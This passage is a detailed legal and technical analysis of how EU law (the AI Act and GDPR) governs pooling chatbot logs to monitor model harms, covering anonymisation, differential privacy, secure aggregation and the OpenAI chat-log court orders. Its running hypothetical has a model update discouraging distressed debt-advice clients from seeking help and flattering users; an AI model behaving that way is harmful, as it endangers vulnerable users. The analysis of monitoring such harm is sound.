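The contrast with Article 55 suggests that when lawmakers wanted to authorise the use of sensitive data, they did so explicitly. This argument is less conclusive for ordinary personal data, which need no special exception. But the debt-advice firm's logs contain health details, and Article 55 has none of the safeguards that an exception for those details requires. EU medicines law is much better on this point because it specifies which cases companies must report, to whom and by when.

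### The promised joint guidance

In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS said that the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, due later that year. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that the guidelines would not be delayed for ongoing changes to the law, and that a draft for public consultation would aim to include practical examples. By June, a first draft was expected soon and a final version possibly by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026). An EDPB legal officer said the guidelines would cover areas such as transparency.

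Regulators could use guidelines to state whether they regard Article 55 as a legal obligation to process conversations, though guidelines can't create a legal basis that the Act lacks. An example of a model provider asking its business customers for logs would help more than another general statement that both laws apply.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model. Both powers have applied since August 2026, along with fines for providers that refuse.

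The July amendments gave the Office wider powers over certain finished systems. These include systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as the ChatGPT and Claude apps, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Office can inspect business premises, copy records and order a company to preserve the data needed to check its compliance. It can also request information informally or by formal decision. A company may decline to answer an informal request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer, but it has to comply with a formal decision.

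An order to preserve particular logs would serve much better as a legal obligation under the GDPR than the general duty in Article 55, because it could specify the data and the reason for keeping them. But the Office can't issue one to the debt-advice firm, because the firm did not make the model its chatbot uses. National authorities supervise the chatbot and could investigate it if they had sufficient reason to think it endangered people's health.

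*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential business information and trade secrets they receive. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their work, and must delete them when they no longer need them. *Recital 167* (European Commission) presents confidentiality as a condition for trustful cooperation. A piece on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that confidential disclosure to authorities can protect trade secrets while still allowing meaningful oversight. It cites competition cases, in which courts can allow only a small group, known as a confidentiality ring, to see sensitive documents.

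None of these provisions expressly covers whether the Office may combine data from several providers. It can probably compare figures it has lawfully obtained if it needs the comparison to supervise the providers. The amendments allow information collected under the new powers to be used only for the purpose of the AI Act, and comparing providers' compliance serves that purpose. For example, the Office could ask five providers in what share of conversations their own apps discouraged distressed users from seeking help, and then investigate the provider with the highest share.

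A permanent central archive of conversations would be much harder to justify. The Office's requests must relate to a company's compliance, and the rules on necessity and deletion would prevent it from keeping text in case it became useful later. The Commission must also follow the EU institutions' own version of the GDPR. The medicines agency runs EudraVigilance under a law that requires it to maintain a common database, but the AI Act gives the AI Office no similar task for chat logs.

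### The 400 deployers under the Act

Suppose the model in the hypothetical poses systemic risk, and that one of the 400 deployers is a software company whose recruitment tool employers use. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the software company and the employers will have monitoring duties from December 2027 if the tool is new or has changed significantly by then. The debt-advice firm will have no such duties.

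| Party | What it must do | Whose data it may ask for | What it may refuse under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | Assess systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents | All 400 deployers', without a power to compel them | Deployers' requests for other customers' data |
| Debt-advice firm | No monitoring under the high-risk rules | Its own chatbot's | The model provider's request for logs or counts |
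| Recruitment software company, from December 2027 | Monitor its tool and report serious incidents | The employers' | The model provider's request for logs |
| Employers using the tool, from December 2027 | Monitor it, keep its logs for six months and report risks | Their own | The software company's request for routine logs |
| AI Office | Supervise the model's provider | The model provider's | Requests to disclose confidential information |

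A contract can change the entries in the last column. The software company could require employers to share certain logs as a condition of using the tool, and the model's provider could do the same with its customers. The Act doesn't forbid such terms, but the GDPR would still apply to any personal data they covered.

After the update, the model's provider is therefore the only company in the hypothetical with a duty to look for harm across all 400 products, and the Act gives it no right to the data it needs. The debt-advice firm can see the conversations but has no duty to search them. It also doesn't have to warn the model's provider under Article 26(5), which covers only high-risk systems. Even if the chatbot were high-risk, the firm wouldn't have to warn the model's provider, because the article requires reports to the provider of the system, which is the firm itself.

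Incident reports would not fill the gap. Suppose one in every 200 people whom the model discourages from seeking help later comes to serious harm. The update would then raise the expected number of serious incidents across all 400 products from two a month to four. Even if the provider heard about every incident, a month with four would be weak evidence of a change, because about one month in seven would have four or more at the old rate. The doubling in harmful conversations would be far easier to detect, but the Act doesn't require anyone to count them.

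## When pooled logs count as anonymous, from the 2014 guidance to the 2026 tests

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If the provider could make the 400 deployers' logs anonymous, data protection law would let it keep them for years, study them for any purpose and share them with any researcher. It would need no legal basis and no exception for health details, though contracts and trade secrecy would still bind it.

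Replacing names with codes only pseudonymises the data, and free text rarely meets the stricter standard for anonymity. An analyst can make a table less identifying by replacing dates of birth with decades, but free text is harder to generalise. The debt-advice client mentioned her €9,000 debt, her antidepressants and her husband's gambling. Each detail could apply to thousands of people, but together with her employer's name they might identify her, and her sister would recognise her even without that name. If the provider deleted all these details, an assessor could no longer tell that she was distressed, and her distress is what makes the model's reply harmful.

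Producing anonymous data also involves processing personal data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft from July 2026, this processing needs a legal basis, and an Article 9 exception if the data include health details. A firm that runs a classifier over its clients' chats to produce a count therefore needs a legal basis for running the classifier, even if the count is anonymous.

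### Three risks and the "reasonably likely" test

In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor named three risks in supposedly anonymous data, which were singling out, linking and inference. The new draft turns them into three criteria:

| Criterion | What the data must not allow | How the client's chat could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | Finding a combination of details that only one person has | Hardly anyone else's conversation contains the same facts |
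| No linkage | Matching a record to information about the same person elsewhere | She may have told the same story on a forum for gamblers' families |
| No inference | Drawing a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person | A colleague who knows she used the service could learn about her medication |

A guess based on a general pattern does not count as an inference in this sense. If the logs showed that gamblers' partners are often depressed, a neighbour might guess that she is too, but the neighbour could make the same guess even if her chat had never been in the data.

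Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail one may still be anonymous if nobody could realistically use that failure to identify anyone. Almost every long chat is unique, so whether chat logs are anonymous usually depends on whether someone could match a chat to a person.

Under the "reasonably likely" test, data can be anonymous if the chance of a match is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. The EU's Court of Justice disregards a method of identification if it is impossible in practice, if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law forbids it. In its draft, the EDPB interprets these limits narrowly. A company can't assume that a recipient lacks the skill to identify people, because the recipient could hire someone, and it should be wary of assuming that the recipient lacks a motive. A promise in a contract is not a legal prohibition and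 can only complement technical measures. The company must also consider hackers if a leak is realistic. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so data that are anonymous today may not stay anonymous.

### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the Court ruled on whether coded data can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The case followed the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, with codes instead of names, to the accounting firm Deloitte without having told the commenters it would. Some of them complained to the EDPS, which found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that finding.

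The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set aside the lower court's decision and sent the case back. According to the Court's press release, a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments were information about their authors. But coded data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient, even though they still are for the sender. (EU lawmakers are now debating whether to write something similar into the GDPR's definition of personal data.)

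The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. An organisation owes that duty to the people whose data it collects, so the duty depends on whether the organisation could identify them when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later.

### Sending stripped logs to a safety institute

Suppose the provider deletes the names it can find, replaces account numbers with codes and sends a month of conversations from all 400 deployers to an AI safety institute.

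The conversation with the client is personal data for the debt-advice firm, which knows who she is. It is also personal data for the provider while the provider acts as the firm's processor, even if the provider knows her only by a code. The EDPB looks at whether the processor's controller can identify the person, since otherwise companies could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The same rule applies to the institute if it only carries out someone else's instructions.

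An institute that designs its own study is in a better position, because anonymity then depends on what the institute itself could find out. The draft gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, and says regulators should assess those excerpts from the institute's point of view.

The logs could still be personal data for the safety institute. If it is a public body with a legal power to demand customer records, it could use that power to identify the client, and the draft treats means provided by law as reasonably likely to be used. The logs would also be personal data if the institute was likely to pass them to someone who might recognise her. Even without special powers, the institute might be able to identify her from her story by using a search engine and capable AI models.

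Full conversations would therefore probably still be personal data when held by the institute. A record containing only the month, the type of product and the label "discouraged from seeking help" could well be anonymous for the institute, even if the firm could match it to her chat.

After *EDPS v SRB*, the firm would still have its own duties even if it stripped identifying details from the logs. It would need a legal basis for sharing them, and it should have told clients about the institute when it collected their data. The EDPB also warns controllers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable. Companies use "de-identified" for chats they hand over in lawsuits.

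### The search data that Google has to share

The most detailed recent test of anonymised free text concerns web searches. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Alphabet must first anonymise users' personal data, and the European Commission specified how in July 2026. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) compares the Commission's rules with the EDPB's draft and then reports an attempt to identify people in the data.

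In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users. It had replaced user names with codes, but journalists still identified one woman from her searches.

The Commission's rules remove much more than names:

- Google deletes user, device and internet addresses, and keeps the day of a search but not the time.
- It deletes any search that contains a name or other specific term unless more than 50 signed-in users searched for that term in the previous 13 months. It also deletes the longest 5% of searches in each language.
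- It gives only a broad region, and only if at least 1,000 signed-in users that day shared the same region, language and type of device.
- It groups at most three related searches, so recipients get fragments and not a person's search history.

Recipients must also keep the data in a separate computing environment, must not link them with other data or try to identify anyone, and must submit to audits.

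In a motivated intruder test, a competent person with ordinary resources tries to re-identify people. Six researchers did this for three weeks in October and November 2026, using searches from March to August in six EU countries. They worked mainly from lists of real people with public profiles, such as conference speakers, and used AI models to guess which searches each person had made. Google's staff checked the guesses against the accounts behind the searches and reported only totals, so the researchers never learned which guesses were right.

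| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| People targeted | 98,501 |
| Proposed matches | 1,972 |
| Confirmed | 93 |
| Wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear, for example because the user was not signed in | 761 |
| Average effort per confirmed match | 3 hours, or about €105 |

The researchers identified 0.094% of their targets. Before the test, they had set 0.47% as the highest rate they would consider an insignificant risk. They reached that limit by adjusting a 5% limit in existing standards for the recipients' safeguards, errors in the data and the possibility of five separate attacks. The rate was well below the limit overall and in every country, though one Belgian region exceeded it. If every unclear match were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, above the limit, but d'Entremont and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

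Alphabet funded the study, provided the computing environment and judged the matches, although the researchers say it had no part in designing the study or interpreting the results. The researchers could not target friends or relatives, who are often the easiest people to recognise, and they lacked the other data a rival search engine would hold. But they also ignored restrictions a real recipient would have to follow, and people with detailed public profiles are probably easier to find than most.

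The result is encouraging for Google's data, but it is an average, and the EDPB wants the risk to be insignificant for each person in a dataset. A rate of 0.094% means about 940 people in every million. A cost of €105 per match would not deter anyone with a serious motive. The main protection was that about 95% of the proposed matches were wrong or unclear, and an attacker without Google's help could not have told which ones were right.

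There is also a dispute about what counts as singling someone out. Under the EDPB's draft, it could be enough that a record is unique in the whole population, or an attacker might also have to be able to connect the record to a particular person. The Commission requires that connection, which d'Entremont and colleagues find reasonable. If uniqueness alone were enough, hardly any collection of full chats could ever be anonymous.

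### Why the recipients remain subject to the GDPR

Although the test found a low risk, d'Entremont and colleagues conclude that the rival search engines must still comply with the GDPR. The Commission's rules are meant to protect the people who typed the searches, but people also search for their neighbours, patients and former partners. Some of those names will remain in the data, because the rules keep any name that enough users have searched for and because name-detection software misses some.

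Nobody can reliably separate the searches that reveal something about another person from the rest. Under the EDPB's draft, a holder that can't handle the personal and anonymous parts of a dataset separately must treat all of it as personal data. The Commission accepts this. It describes each search engine as an independent controller that needs its own legal basis, and suggests legitimate interests as that basis.

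The researchers also found that neither the Commission's rules nor its tests directly address inference, where someone learns a fact about a person without finding that person's own searches. Their own test didn't measure it either, because that would have required rerunning Google's anonymisation with and without a given user's data.

Chat logs would have the same problem, as in the example of the client's husband. Even if no client in the logs could be identified, an institute that received them could still hold personal data about people the clients mentioned.

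Applying the Commission's rules to chats would also destroy much of their value. The rules would delete her longest messages and any message with an unusual name in it, and cut the rest into fragments of three. The model's claim that a counsellor would not understand might survive without the message that showed her distress. An assessor would then see an odd comment about counsellors but could not tell that it had done harm.

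### How well chats and summaries hide their authors

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, measured how often a provider could link a chat sent without account details to a user whose earlier chats it had. They used more than 175,000 real conversations from two public collections, one of general chatbot use and one of programmers working with AI coding tools.

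They set the attack so that it wrongly identified at most 10% of people who were not in the provider's records. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one chat for roughly 50–75% of the programmers and up to 10% of the general users, compared with at most 5% and 1% for random guessing. Software that replaced identifying details or disguised the writing style made very little difference.

The figure for programmers comes from only about 30 people, and linking one chat out of many counted as a success. The attack also identifies an account, not a name. It matters most for providers, because one that deletes account numbers from a safety archive but keeps the same users' other chats may be able to link the archived chats back to their accounts. A safety institute without those other chats could not do this, though Pham and colleagues also grouped anonymous chats by author much better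 than chance.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent with internet access used text to identify by name users of the forum Hacker News and people interviewed for an Anthropic study. In their controlled tests on online profiles, AI methods identified up to 68% of the people with 90% of the matches correct, while the best older method identified almost none.

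One alternative is to release summaries and keep the chats private. Anthropic's tool for this is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. It has a model answer questions about each conversation, groups similar answers and writes a short description of each group. In 2026 three outside research groups used it to study about 250,000 conversations each, and received only descriptions and counts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

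Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute in *CLIOPATRA* that this settles the matter. They attacked their own copy of the tool, using invented medical chats, and recovered the patient's condition in up to 65% of cases. Their attacker already knew a few facts about the target and could tamper with what the tool analysed. Anthropic considers such tampering possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy test should assume a stronger attacker than today's most likely one.

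Anthropic's objection is plausible in the case of an outsider who doesn't know when a study will run. The 65% still shows that several layers of filtering can fail. The pilot also included no API or enterprise customer data, so it did not test the kind of pool the 400 deployers would form.

### Differential privacy

Totals can reveal information about people as well as firms. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers earn €480,000 together, so anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Two overlapping counts of harmful conversations could expose a client in the same way.

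Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to a result before anyone sees it. The noise has to be large enough that the published number would look much the same with or without any one person's data. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

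A smaller ε (epsilon) gives people stronger protection. If ε is 1, including the client's data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the client had had a harmful conversation could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7% after seeing the result. The EDPB's draft uses a similar comparison for inference, based on whether a conclusion would still follow if the person's record were missing.

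To apply this to the pool, the deployers first limit how much one person can affect the count. If they include at most 20 conversations per person each month, removing one person lowers the number of harmful conversations by at most 20. The standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the largest possible effect of one person divided by ε, here 20/1 = 20. The probability of noise of size x is proportional to e^(−|x|/20), so a shift of 20 changes it by a factor of at most e, as the definition requires. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 28.

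The update in the hypothetical raised the expected number of harmful conversations from 400 to 800 a month. The noise has a standard deviation of 28 and normal chance variation has one of 20, for a combined standard deviation of about 35. The rise of 400 is still more than 11 times that.

The rise is much harder to detect if each deployer adds its own noise because it doesn't trust the assessor with its true count. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, so the total across 400 deployers has a standard deviation of √400 × 28.3, or about 566. The rise of 400 is then only 0.7 standard deviations, and reaching three would take about 18 months of counts at the new rate.

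The deployers could avoid much of this by counting people instead of conversations. If each reports how many people had at least one harmful conversation, one person can change that count by at most 1, and the noise per deployer falls to about 1.4.

| What the deployers count | Who adds the noise | Total noise | Size of the rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Nobody | 0 | 20 |
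| Conversations | The assessor, once | 28 | 11.5 |
| Conversations | Each deployer | 566 | 0.7 |
| People affected | Each deployer | 28 | 11.5 |

The last row assumes that every case involves a different person. Counting people also misses harm that builds up when one user keeps coming back. Sharma and colleagues suspected this kind of harm but could not track it.

The noise hides changes in small groups most. If the update affected only the 20 deployers that serve people in financial trouble, their count of conversations would rise from 20 to 40. Noise of 28 would hide that rise even if it were added only once. Counting people instead of conversations, and adding the noise once, would leave a rise of about four standard deviations.

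The protection also weakens with repetition, because the values of ε add up. A client who uses the service every month for a year would have protection of only ε = 12 against someone who combined all the results, and e¹² is more than 160,000. Her protection is also weaker if she uses several of the 400 products. Each firm can enforce the limit of 20 for its own clients, but it cannot tell that she also uses another firm's chatbot unless the firms share identities, which would create a new privacy problem.

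Differential privacy does little to protect the firms' own secrets. Noise of 28 is tiny compared with 50,000 conversations a month, so a deployer that added it to its reported traffic would still effectively reveal the true figure.

### Adding up counts that nobody can see

Secure aggregation lets an assessor learn a total without seeing the numbers that went into it. Suppose three firms have 2, 1 and 3 harmful conversations. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts:

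| Firm | True count | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +57, +20 | 79 |
| B | 1 | −57, +34 | −22 |
| C | 3 | −20, −34 | −51 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel in the total, so the assessor learns that there were 6 cases but not which firm had them. Real systems use very large random numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so no one can learn anything from a single masked number.

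This solves the noise problem. Because nobody sees any one firm's count, each of the 400 deployers can add a small share of the noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, instead of the full 28. There is a known way to choose the shares so that they add up to exactly one draw of Laplace noise. The assessor then receives a total with noise of 28, as if a trusted party had added it once, and the rise of 400 stays visible. That total would very probably be anonymous for everyone who received it.

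The method requires all the deployers to run the same classifier, apply the same limits and report for the same period. If one firm drops out after agreeing its masks, the remaining masks no longer cancel out, so the system needs a way to recover. Four hundred firms form 79,800 pairs, so software has to manage the secrets. The provider is the obvious company to supply that software, but it could unmask every firm if it also held the secrets.

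Some trust is still necessary. If 399 firms showed the assessor their numbers, it could subtract them from the total to find the last firm's count, with hardly any noise to protect that firm's clients. A firm whose faulty classifier reported 5,000 cases would also ruin the total, and the masks would prevent the assessor from seeing which firm was responsible. Cryptographers can add proofs that each number lies within an allowed range, but these proofs can't show that a firm classified its conversations correctly.

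### Harms that nobody has defined yet

A count can only track a harm that someone has already described. An assessor had thought that the model might discourage distressed people from seeking help and had written a classifier for that failure, so the 400 deployers could measure how often it happened. If the update had also made the model recommend a particular type of high-interest loan, the count would not have changed. Someone or something has to read conversations to notice a fault like that.

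A model can do much of the reading. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool, argues that people could not read millions of messages a day and that the work could distress them. But the minimum group sizes that protect privacy also remove rare problems from the results. A problem found in 4 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 10 times in a sample of 250,000. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum, which this problem would reach only in a sample of about 1.25 million. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums to improve privacy, which would make rare harms even harder to find.

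The model's summaries can also mislead. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will supply one, and that it sometimes gives the worst interpretation of a conversation. Researchers see only the summaries, and Anthropic says of its pilot that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on public chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

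However, one deployer can discover a fault that all of them then measure. The debt-advice firm already holds its clients' conversations, and its staff could read a small sample, subject to the legal conditions for that new use. If they noticed the loan recommendations, they could describe the fault to the assessor without quoting any client. The assessor could turn the description into a classifier for all 400 deployers to run on their own logs. This works only if at least one deployer reads some of its logs and is willing to report a fault in its own product.

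## Court orders and human review of stored chats, 2025 and 2026

Chat logs that help an assessor look for harm are also useful to other people. In 2025 and 2026, newspapers suing OpenAI obtained court orders over stored ChatGPT conversations, and journalists found that contractors were reading other conversations to improve the product. Users probably hadn't considered that their conversations could be used in these ways.

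### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in New York for copyright infringement. They say ChatGPT reproduces their articles, so they wanted its output logs as evidence. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any of those logs.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise delete. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats of users who had asked for deletion, and whether any law prevented this. OpenAI replied that privacy laws in many countries let users delete their data. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would set the chats aside without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed it from then on to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete,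 even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that this would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. It also argued that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it already kept. Wang's second *Order* (2025), of 16 May, rejected the protest. She gave the example of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If such users delete more chats than others, the remaining chats will make copying look rarer than it is. District Judge Sidney Stein agreed in June that this was a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

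Safety assessors face the same bias. If the debt-advice firm's clients tend to delete upsetting conversations, assessors who see only the remaining logs will underestimate the harm. The court dealt with this by suspending deletion for nearly everyone. A firm could instead run its classifier before a client deletes anything and keep only the count.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever"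 (Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025)).

The order would have covered the debt-advice firm if it used the API on standard terms. In April the firm could truthfully have told clients that OpenAI would delete their messages within 30 days. By June that would have been false, although neither company had changed its policy. Some businesses saw the order as a possible breach of contract by OpenAI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Organisations also hurried to get zero data retention, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). Zero data retention protects them from the next such order, but it also means safety assessors can't study their text.

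### The conflict with European deletion rights

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased in several situations, such as when the controller no longer needs the data. A controller can refuse if EU law or the law of an EU member state requires it to keep the data, but an American court order doesn't qualify. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though a company may have other grounds for a transfer.

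A controller can also refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. OpenAI was defending against one, so this exception was its best argument. But to use it, OpenAI would have had to tell European regulators that it needed every deleted chat for the case, which would have contradicted its argument to Wang that those chats would add almost nothing.

OpenAI therefore risked sanctions in New York if it deleted the chats and complaints in Europe if it kept them. On its own page, OpenAI asked whether the order violated the GDPR, but answered only that it had to follow the law and that the newspapers' demand did not match its privacy standards. The debt-advice firm would have been worse off because its client could demand erasure from it, as the controller, but it could not make OpenAI comply.

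The two sides ended most of this conflict by agreement, so the court never had to resolve it. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, wherever the users were. The list includes Spanish and British web addresses, so a few Europeans may still be unable to have their chats erased.

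### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The newspapers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had never deleted. They first asked for 1.4 billion chats, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The Decoder later reported that they demanded to search 120 million and that OpenAI offered 20 million in response.

OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million chats. It proposed running its own search of the sample and producing only the chats that might contain newspaper text, along with general figures on how people had used ChatGPT. The newspapers refused, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

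OpenAI (2025) objected that, as the newspapers conceded, more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant to their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their work. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. Wang answered that chats without copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

A safety assessor also needs the harmless conversations, to calculate a rate, but usually only their number, whereas the newspapers' lawyers obtained the text.

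Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The sample was a tiny part of what OpenAI held, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a confidentiality order restricted the recipients. A Times spokesperson told Fox News, in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that no user's privacy was at risk. The law firm Anderson Kill is less certain, because it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed the identifying details. Full chats rarely meet the GDPR's test for anonymity, even without names.

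OpenAI had also argued that the court should choose the method that burdened users least. Stein replied that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring this, and that Wang didn't have to explain why she had rejected the keyword search (*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). Under the GDPR's necessity test, by contrast, a method can be unlawful if a less intrusive one would work. A provider could design a pool that passes the European test and still have to hand over far more of it in an American lawsuit.

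The two orders covered different chats:

| | Order to preserve, May 2025 | Order to produce 20 million, upheld January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Chats due for deletion from 13 May to 26 September 2025 | Random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Consumer plans | Yes | Yes, except temporary and deleted chats |
| Team plan, later renamed Business | Yes | No |
| API | Yes, unless the customer had zero data retention | No |
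| Enterprise and Edu plans | No | No |
| Who could read the chats | A small OpenAI legal and security team | The newspapers' outside lawyers and technical consultants |

The newspapers' lawyers therefore did not get the deleted chats through the sample of 20 million chats. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was not giving the preserved data to anyone "at this time".

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, more than four times the earlier number. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these logs as recently discovered and report that the parties were to discuss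 privacy safeguards in a confidential meeting.

In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing tools that could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November they were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

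### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

The second case involved no court. On 14 September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors check, for example, whether the chatbot flatters users or pretends to be human.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs software to remove personal information before they read the chats. The company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. According to Constantin (2026), *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses and where the person may live. Such a summary could undo much of the protection that removing names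 provides.

OpenAI had told users about this only in general terms. Its policy allows "a limited number" of authorised staff and trusted service providers to access content for purposes that include improving its models, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve models. When 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked where OpenAI told users that humans might read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared.

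Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

Ten months earlier, while fighting the newspapers, OpenAI had described plans to encrypt chats so that even it could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases might reach a "small, highly vetted team" of reviewers. The plan covered future safety checks, so the contractors' work on product quality doesn't strictly contradict it, but a user who read it could easily have concluded that hardly anyone would see their chats.

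Constantin argues that, under the *EDPS v SRB* judgment, OpenAI had to inform European users when it collected their data. That does not settle whether a policy and a help page were enough. In the US, two users filed a proposed class action on 16 September, claiming that OpenAI had misled them by letting "strangers" at other companies review chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

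Other companies give clearer notice. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review for users who have switched the setting on, and Google's Gemini app displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

OpenAI runs this review separately from the teams that look for threats and self-harm, but reading a conversation can serve both purposes. A chatbot that flatters users may also confirm their delusions, which Sharma and colleagues counted as a harm. So a rule that conversations are "for safety only" would not clearly have barred these reviewers from reading them.

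### Whether a safety pool would stay one

Suppose the provider stores conversations from all 400 deployers and promises to use them only for safety. That promise limits their use only as far as the law enforces it. The provider's product team might later decide that reducing flattery counts as safety, and the provider may also be able to change its own policy. The deployers would have a claim against the provider if it broke the promise, but the promise doesn't bind a court, which might order the provider to hand the conversations to someone suing it.

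Police investigating a violent attack may also want the data, including what an AI company had flagged and when. Russell writes in *Your AI conversations aren't private, and here is the proof* that OpenAI admitted its systems had flagged an account for possible violence before its user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

These cases are only indirect evidence about safety pools. OpenAI had not assembled either collection to assess safety, so neither case tested a promise to use data only for that purpose. The closest parallel is the API text covered by the preservation order, because OpenAI normally keeps API logs to monitor abuse. The order required OpenAI to store that text for longer, but the 20 million chats included none of it.

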